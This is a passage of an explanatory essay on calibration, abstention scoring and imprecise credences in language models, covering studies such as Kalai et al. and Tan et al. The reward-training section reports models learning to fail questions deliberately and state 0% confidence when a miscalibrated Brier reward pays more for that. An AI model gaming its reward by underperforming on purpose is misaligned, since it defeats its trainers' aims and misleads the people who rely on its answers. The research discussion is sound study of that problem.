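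The way the model picked the conjectures probably explains part of this. If its estimates contained random errors, it would mostly have picked conjectures it had overrated. But a calibrated forecaster would have allowed for that, and the conjectures it gave 60% would still have worked out 60% of the time. Solving a tenth of a list of open research problems is also a remarkable result, which shows that a model can be very capable and still misjudge its own ability.

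### When "I don't know" pays

A model that doesn't know an answer can abstain instead of giving one with a low probability. Kalai et al. argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that developers have been discouraging abstention.

Guessing starts when a model is trained to predict text. If someone's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, a well-calibrated model spreads its probability over all the possible dates, as the principle of indifference recommends, and then writes one of them. Its probabilities are reasonable, but the reader sees a definite date that is almost certainly wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that the rate of such errors is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

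Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests that developers use to compare models score this reply the same as a wrong answer, so a guess can raise the score but not lower it. Kalai and his co-authors examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that could give any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even that one might score "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

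On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, but if each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, it scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5 mini scores about −5.

The proposed remedy is to choose a threshold *t* and state the scoring in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). A model with a chance *p* of being right expects to earn

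*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

by answering. This is more than 0 exactly when *p*(1 − *t*) is more than (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. So answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. With no penalty the threshold is 0, and the model should always guess.

Kalai and his co-authors tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering. In the DeepMind study of thresholds, GPT-4o was far too cautious, so models can answer either too often or too rarely for a stated threshold.

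To reduce errors, the researchers also had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would discourage a developer from adopting it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models showed the same pattern.

Like the Brier score, the threshold rule does not distinguish an even split of credence from having no opinion. At a threshold of 75%, a model should abstain on the coin, and it should abstain on the rivers in either case.

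A low threshold doesn't distinguish the coin from the rivers either. At 25%, a wrong answer loses a third of a point, so a guess scores ½ − ½ × ⅓ = ⅓ of a point on average, both for the coin and for a balanced set of river questions. A model with a vacuous credence might decline the river questions, because its credence doesn't rule out getting them all wrong. It would then score 0, while a model that picked rivers at random would average a third of a point. Training on this score would push the first model to behave as if its credence were 50%.

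### Applying and disputing the remedy

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) state the payoffs in the prompt and do no further training. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4, so answering has the higher expected score when the model's confidence is above 70%. They also ask the model for its confidence and give it principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. If the model abstains, they then make it guess.

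Without the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of a set of questions about little-known facts, and 53% of those answers were wrong. With the prompt, it answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. It declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong, but also 19% of those it would have got right. The prompt also improved the Brier score of the model's stated confidence from 0.218 to 0.186.

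For this model, though, stated confidence was a better guide to which questions to answer than the payoffs were. When the researchers took the same number of answers in order of stated confidence, only 32% were wrong. Averaged over the three models they tested, the full prompt did better. Merely inviting a model to say "I don't know" when unsure was unreliable. Given that invitation, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions.

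In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) agrees that benchmarks should count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, but thinks developers should also report abstention rates and calibration. He separates abstaining for lack of knowledge from refusing on safety grounds and from giving a partial answer, because counting all three as "I don't know" would mix up ignorance with policy. He cites an index that deducts a point for each wrong answer, on which only three of 36 models scored above zero.

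High penalties for wrong answers also require a reliable answer key. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test. If the key were wrong that often and the threshold were 90%, a model that was always right would lose 9 points on each question with a wrong key, and its average score would fall from 1 to about 0.35.

Kalai and his co-authors concede that real users rarely state a threshold. If a test states one, it measures whether a model can follow that threshold, but not whether the model can judge for itself how serious a mistake would be. Their scheme also does not account for hedged replies such as "I would guess that A is longer, but I'm not sure".

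### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can train a model with a reward that depends on both its answer and its stated confidence. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that using a proper scoring rule alone as the reward can fail badly. For example, a model can always get the best possible Brier score, 0, by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0%.

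The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B with several rewards. The table shows how often it then answered questions correctly. The questions came with source texts, some of which the researchers had removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a right answer | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Minus the Brier score | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 point for a right answer, minus the Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
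| 1 point for a right answer, minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

A short calculation explains the last two rows. A model that has a chance *p* of being right and honestly states *p* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% gets a reward of 0. Under the third reward, an honest attempt has an expected value of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which is never below 0, so the model never does better by failing on purpose. Under the fourth, the expected value is *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative if *p* is below one half, so the model does better by deliberately failing questions it would probably get wrong. As this predicts, accuracy fell proportionally most on the hard questions.

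Some of the models that gave up wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0%. The researchers leave open whether a model that lacks information should answer "not enough information" with 100% confidence or make a guess with confidence near zero.

The third reward is closely related to Kalai's thresholds. We can treat a stated confidence of *c* as an instruction to answer in every test whose threshold is below *c* and to abstain in the rest. Suppose we draw the threshold *t* at random from 0 to 1 with density 2(1 − *t*), so that low thresholds are more common. A right answer then earns 2*c* − *c*² on average, and a wrong one loses *c*². Since 2*c* − *c*² equals 1 − (1 − *c*)², the average reward is exactly 1 point for a right answer, or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. Tan and his co-authors prove a general version of this result. Stated numbers and abstentions share a blind spot because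 a proper score for confidence is a sum of many threshold tests.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same reward in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. Training with this reward cut their model's calibration error on factual questions from 0.383 to 0.049 and its Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Always stating 35.8% would give a Brier score of about 0.23, so the model had learned to do more than lower its confidence on every question. The share of its errors with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 89% to 4%.

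### Models that are consistently wrong

All these rewards require someone to know the right answers. After training, the model has to estimate its confidence on new questions from what it can compute itself. Yax and colleagues trained ten models to predict their own accuracy, and on unfamiliar questions the predictions tracked consistency, which is how concentrated a model's probability is on one option.

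Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. Training raised the average to 0.73, but Qwen3.5 9B illustrates a serious failure that this average hides. On medical topics left out of its training, its predicted accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its actual accuracy. When it reliably chose the same incorrect option, it expected to be right, so its predictions were badly wrong. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for blind guessing among four options, although its actual accuracy on many questions was lower.

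The same model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy on arithmetic, where the test questions were very similar to the training questions. It had apparently learned which kinds of sum it gets wrong. This knowledge didn't transfer to other subjects. On science and medicine questions, the predictions of models trained on arithmetic went back to following consistency. All ten models were small and answered without reasoning first, so larger models that reason may do better.

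Some methods deliberately train models to base their stated confidence on the consistency of their answers. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) sample ten answers to each question and group those with the same meaning. They reward the model for saying "sure" if its answer belongs to a group of at least five, and "unsure" otherwise. A model could earn this reward by repeating one wrong answer ten times, so they add a separate reward for correct answers. This encourages better answers during training, but the model is still rewarded for saying "sure" when it consistently gives the same wrong answer.

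*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found that confidence estimates based on simple agreement across paraphrases of a question were very poorly calibrated and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

For the obscure rivers, swapping the names exposes a model that is consistent only because it always picks the river named first. But a model that has learned a false length for one river from an error repeated across many websites will give the same wrong answer in either order. Yax and his co-authors suggest that such an error may be impossible to detect from inside the model, because a firmly held false belief can produce the same internal signal as a true one. Only checking an outside source, such as an atlas, would reveal it.

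## Scoring answers given as ranges

Proper scoring rules reward someone with a single credence for reporting it honestly, but ranges are harder to score. If a range counts as correct whenever it contains the truth value, a model could be correct on every question by answering "0 to 1". If we score the midpoint instead, "0 to 1", "0.3 to 0.7" and "0.5" all get a Brier score of 0.25 for the rivers, so a vacuous credence is treated as an even split.

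### Penalties for width

An obvious remedy is to penalise wide ranges. Konek's *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (2023) describes how researchers did this for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected ranges for future cases, hospital admissions and deaths from many teams. The penalty was the width of the range plus, if the true figure fell outside it, 2/*α* times the distance from the figure to the nearer end of the range, where the scorers choose *α*. By November 2021 the researchers were combining the forecasts of the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks.

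Suppose we use this score for the length of a river, with *α* = 0.2. A range of 300 to 500 kilometres gets a penalty of 200 if the river is 450 kilometres long. If the river is 550 kilometres long, the penalty is 200 + 10 × 50 = 700. Raising the upper end by a kilometre adds 1 to the penalty for width, but reduces the penalty for missing by 10 if the river is longer than the new upper end. This lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance that the river is longer is above 10%. The range with the lowest expected penalty therefore leaves a 10% chance on each side. With *α* = 0.5, it leaves 25% on each side.

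This works well for a team that has a single probability distribution over the number of deaths. But the range summarises that distribution, so its width doesn't show whether the team was unsure which distribution to use.

The problem is worse for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the penalty is the squared distance from the truth value to the nearest end of the range, plus *c* times the width. For a range from *d* to 1 − *d*, the penalty is *d*² + *c*(1 − 2*d*) whichever answer is true. For *c* up to one half, it is lowest when *d* equals *c*. The table shows the best report for someone who knows that a coin is fair.

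| *c* | Penalty for "0.5" | Penalty for "0 to 1" | Best report | Its penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

This person's credence is exactly one half in every row, and only *c* determines how wide a range they should report. Someone with a vacuous credence about the rivers who applies maximin should give the same report in each row, so the score doesn't distinguish a vacuous credence about the rivers from a credence of one half about the coin.

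### The impossibility result

No other penalty would solve this, as Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*. They call a score for ranges *proper* if the honest report has an expected score at least as good as any other report's under every probability function in a person's credal set. The score is *strictly proper* if the honest report is also better than each alternative under at least one of those functions. They show that no score for ranges is strictly proper, and that any proper one gives every forecast the same score.

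The idea of the proof is easy to follow for the rivers, with scores as penalties:

1. Someone with a vacuous credence has a function in their set that is certain A is longer, and another that is certain it isn't. If the score is proper, "0 to 1" must do at least as well as every other report under both functions. No report can then have a lower penalty than "0 to 1", whichever river is longer.
2. Someone with a credence of exactly one half must expect "0.5" to do at least as well as "0 to 1". Since "0.5" can't do better in either case, the two reports must have the same penalty in both.
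3. The same reasoning applies to "0.8", "0.3 to 0.7" and every other report. All of them must tie with "0 to 1".

The penalty may still depend on which river is longer, as long as it is the same for every report. These steps also allow one exception that the theorem doesn't mention, which is that a proper score can add a penalty when something happens that the report gave a probability of 0. This is little help, because such a score still can't separate "0.5" from "0.1" or from "0 to 1".

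Banning "0 to 1" wouldn't help either. Suppose the widest range allowed is 0.1 to 0.9. If the score is proper, that report must do at least as well as "0.5" under every probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and "0.5" must do at least as well as the range under a probability of 0.5. Their expected penalties are therefore equal at 0.5. The difference between those penalties is linear in the probability, so if the range did better on one side of 0.5, it would do worse on the other. The difference must therefore be zero everywhere.

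Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane published an earlier version of this result in 2012. As Konek states it, no continuous, real-valued score for lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler published a related result in 2015, and Miriam Schoenfield published another in 2017.

### Drawing a rule at random

Singh and colleagues trace the problem to indecision. If a forecaster's credence in "A is longer" runs from 0.2 to 0.8, some functions in the set favour reporting "0.2" over "0.8" and others favour the reverse. The researchers propose that the decision-maker, who will act on the forecast, tell the forecaster how to combine the functions, for example by averaging the expected results or going by the worst one. The decision-maker then applies this rule to the reported range, acts on the result, and pays the forecaster a share of the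 proceeds.

Forecasters can no longer score better by lying, because an honest report leads to the action they would choose under the same rule. But some dishonest reports score equally well. If the rule is to average the two ends of the range, a forecaster whose honest answer is "0.2 to 0.8" can report "0.5" and get the same score, because both reports lead to the same action.

To break these ties, the decision-maker picks the rule at random after receiving the report, so the forecaster knows only how likely each rule is when reporting. Suppose the decision-maker draws a weight *w* uniformly from 0 to 1, gives *w* to the lower end of the range and 1 − *w* to the upper end, and calculates the Brier score of the weighted average. At *w* = 0.25, a forecaster with a range of 0.2 to 0.8 combines their own ends into 0.65, so they do best if the reported ends also combine into 0.65. Only the report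 "0.2 to 0.8" matches at every weight.

In theory, this distinguishes the coin case from the river case. Someone who knows that the coin is fair has an expected Brier score of 0.25 for "0.5" and 0.33 for "0 to 1". Someone with a vacuous credence about the rivers who adopts the decision-maker's weights has an expected score of 0.25 for "0.5" and 0.17 for "0 to 1". Lower scores are better, so the first person should answer "0.5" and the second "0 to 1", which are their honest answers.

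However, the 0.17 oddly assumes that the forecaster adopts the weighted number as their own credence at each draw. Their credence in "A is longer" would then change with a random draw that has nothing to do with rivers. Averaged over the draws, "0 to 1" scores 0.33 whichever river is longer, while "0.5" scores 0.25. A forecaster who applied maximin to these averages instead would report "0.5". Training a language model on this score would also push it towards "50%" for the rivers, because training rewards the scores a model actually gets.

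The decision must also offer enough options for different probabilities to call for different actions. If the only choice is whether to take an umbrella, reports of 0.6 and 0.7 may lead to the same action and the same payment.

### An argument from accuracy

Some philosophers use the impossibility results to argue against imprecise credences themselves. Suppose we want to measure how inaccurate a vacuous credence about the rivers is. The range treats the rivers alike, so its score should be the same whichever is longer. An even split has a Brier score of 0.25, which leaves three possibilities for the range:

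- Its score is above 0.25. An even split is then more accurate whichever river is longer.
- Its score is exactly 0.25. An even split is then just as accurate.
- Its score is below 0.25. A vacuous credence is then more accurate than an even split for a fair coin too, so someone who knows that the coin is fair should give up their credence of one half.

Hardly anyone would accept the third option, and under the other two, accuracy gives no reason to prefer the range. Schoenfield concludes that people who care only about accuracy can't be required to have imprecise credences. If evidence sometimes requires them, rationality must involve something besides accuracy. Schoenfield's argument doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk, unlike Pettigrew's accuracy argument for equal credences.

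According to Singh and colleagues, Konek has argued that the impossibility is an inherent feature of imprecision. A defender of ranges could develop this reply by objecting that the demand for a numerical score begs the question. Numerical scores rank any two states of belief, but defenders of ranges think some things can't be ranked, like the jobs in Oslo and Lima. This objection only explains why someone might be unable to rank their options before they know which river is longer. Once they know, that uncertainty is gone, so the defender needs a separate reason to deny that a number can measure accuracy.

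One possible reason is that a person can make two kinds of error, accepting bets that lose and failing to accept bets that would have won. In *IP Scoring Rules* (2019), Konek urged supporters of imprecise probabilities to develop justifications based on accuracy, which they still lacked. His 2023 paper describes a state of belief by the bets it makes acceptable, and the score adds up both kinds of error once the truth is known. A person with a vacuous credence avoids every losing bet on the rivers but misses every winning one. Reasonable people might differ on how to weigh these errors against each other.

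If losses and missed gains count equally, dollar for dollar, someone with a single credence does best to accept the bets it favours. But suppose losses count three times as much as missed gains. For someone with a credence of one half in A, the expected penalty for buying a one-dollar ticket on A at *q* dollars is ½ × 3*q*, and the expected penalty for refusing is ½ × (1 − *q*). They should therefore buy only below 25 cents and, by the same reasoning, sell only above 75 cents. Someone whose credence runs from 0.25 to 0.75 would buy and sell at the same prices.

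As with *c*, the weights determine the width, and the result is the same for the coin and the rivers. Konek, however, wants to show that for any coherent credal set, some score makes it *admissible*, meaning that no alternative is sure to do better. He isn't looking for one score that makes everyone report honestly. His paper makes progress towards this goal but doesn't fully prove it. Even if he succeeds, the width of a range might reflect how much someone dislikes losing bets rather than how little evidence they have.

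### Validity and calibration of sets

We can also test the calibration of ranges over many questions. For single numbers, calibration and proper scoring have compatible aims, but Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) argue in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* that their aims are not always compatible for ranges.

In *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) study classifiers, programs that assign each input to a category. They build a credal set from the predictions of several classifiers and every weighted mixture of those predictions. The set is *valid* if it contains the true probabilities for every input. Researchers usually can't check this, because they see only one outcome per input. Jürgens and colleagues instead test whether the set is *calibrated*, meaning that at least one mixture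 gives probabilities that match the observed frequencies.

Every valid set is calibrated, so a set that fails the test is invalid, but a calibrated set can be invalid too. Suppose one model gives "A is longer" a probability of 0.2 for every pair of obscure rivers, and another gives it 0.8. An equal mixture of the two gives 0.5 for every pair, which is calibrated if A is longer in half of them. But the lengths are fixed, so the true probability for each pair is 0 or 1, which is outside the range from 0.2 to 0.8.

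The first test of this kind, in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*, by Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2023), uses the same mixture for every input. This can reject sets that are valid. Suppose 90% of a list of claims about European rivers are true, and 10% of a list about Asian rivers:

| | European rivers | Asian rivers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are true | 0.9 | 0.1 |
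| First model's probability | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second model's probability | 0.5 | 0.1 |

No fixed mixture is calibrated, because all the weight must go to the first model for the European claims and to the second for the Asian claims. Jürgens and colleagues let the weights vary with the input and train a neural network on separate data to choose them.

Both tests then check whether the best mixture's calibration error is larger than chance would explain. The researchers repeatedly draw artificial outcomes from a mixture's probabilities and measure the calibration error on them, which shows how large an error to expect from a calibrated mixture. Mortier and colleagues found that sets built from several deep neural networks often failed.

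In simulations with known probabilities, the 2025 test wrongly rejected calibrated sets at about its chosen error rate, while the older test usually didn't reject sets often enough. On real images, the result depended heavily on which measure of calibration error the researchers used.

A vacuous credence passes both tests. The vacuous set contains every probability function, so it is valid and therefore calibrated. It passes even with fixed weights. If 80% of the claims on a list are true, we can mix a model that always gives 1 with one that always gives 0, using weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The mixture gives every claim 0.8, which is calibrated.

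Mortier and colleagues also say that the set should be as small as possible. That counts against the vacuous set, but someone still has to decide how much extra width to accept for a lower risk of leaving out the truth. For obscure rivers there is little room for compromise, because without evidence only the range from 0 to 1 is guaranteed to be valid.

### Comparing stories and bounding reliability

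Some research applies sets to what language models do rather than what they state. In *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025) compared how much people and models vary when they continue a story. They took 500 writing prompts with ten human continuations each and had four small, older models write 100,000 more in total under five settings for choosing words. For each prompt, they measured how much the continuations differed in meaning, vocabulary and grammar. They treated these three measurements as a point, then drew the smallest convex shape around all the points from people and another for each combination of model and setting.

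The best combination scored 0.434 on a scale from 0, where the human and model shapes are disjoint, to 1, where they overlap perfectly. Models trained to follow instructions produced shapes that averaged 172% of the human volume, and the other models' shapes averaged 49%, but neither group matched people significantly better than the other.

The researchers call these shapes credal sets, but each point in them measures variety and is not a probability function. A model that wrote equally varied stories for every prompt would have a tiny shape even if those stories varied widely. The results therefore show that these models' stories vary differently from people's, but they don't show whether the models have imprecise credences.

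*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses ranges to express an assessor's uncertainty about a model's success rate. The assessor treats this rate like the bias of an untested coin, but starts with a set of beta distributions instead of one. The paper's example is a coin that lands heads three times in ten, with starting distributions Beta(*a*, *b*) where *a* and *b* are each between 1 and 3. The probability of heads on the next toss is then (*a* + 3)/(*a* + *b* + 10), which ranges from 4/14 to 6/14, or 0.29 to 0.43. The paper gives a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, which omits the extreme cases. After 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, the range would be only 0.300 to 0.302, so this set avoids belief inertia.

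The full method also uses results on one kind of task to inform estimates for related kinds, and weights each kind by how often users need it. It then estimates the chance that a model will complete several tasks in a row. If the success rate on one task is between 0.80 and 0.87 and the tasks are independent, the chance of ten successes in a row is between 0.11 and 0.25. Independence is a more reasonable assumption for separate chats than for long projects, where one mistake can cause others.

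Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied the method to four models on two sets of coding tasks and two sets of reading questions. They rank Claude Sonnet 4.5 first and GPT-4o second, but this ranking doesn't fit their own data. With their weights, GPT-4o's recorded accuracy is about 68%, compared with about 80% for the other three models.

A simulation with a known success rate of 0.586 also shows how a narrow range can mislead. With tasks weighted by the size of each data set instead of by actual use, the method's central estimates ran from 0.571 to 0.575, all below the true rate. That range covers only the choice of starting curves, so it doesn't allow for wrong weights or chance variation in the results.

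An assessor can at least discover such errors by giving the model more tasks. A success rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so further results can show that a range such as 0.571 to 0.575 is wrong. No result can show that a range of 0 to 1 is wrong for a question about two rivers.
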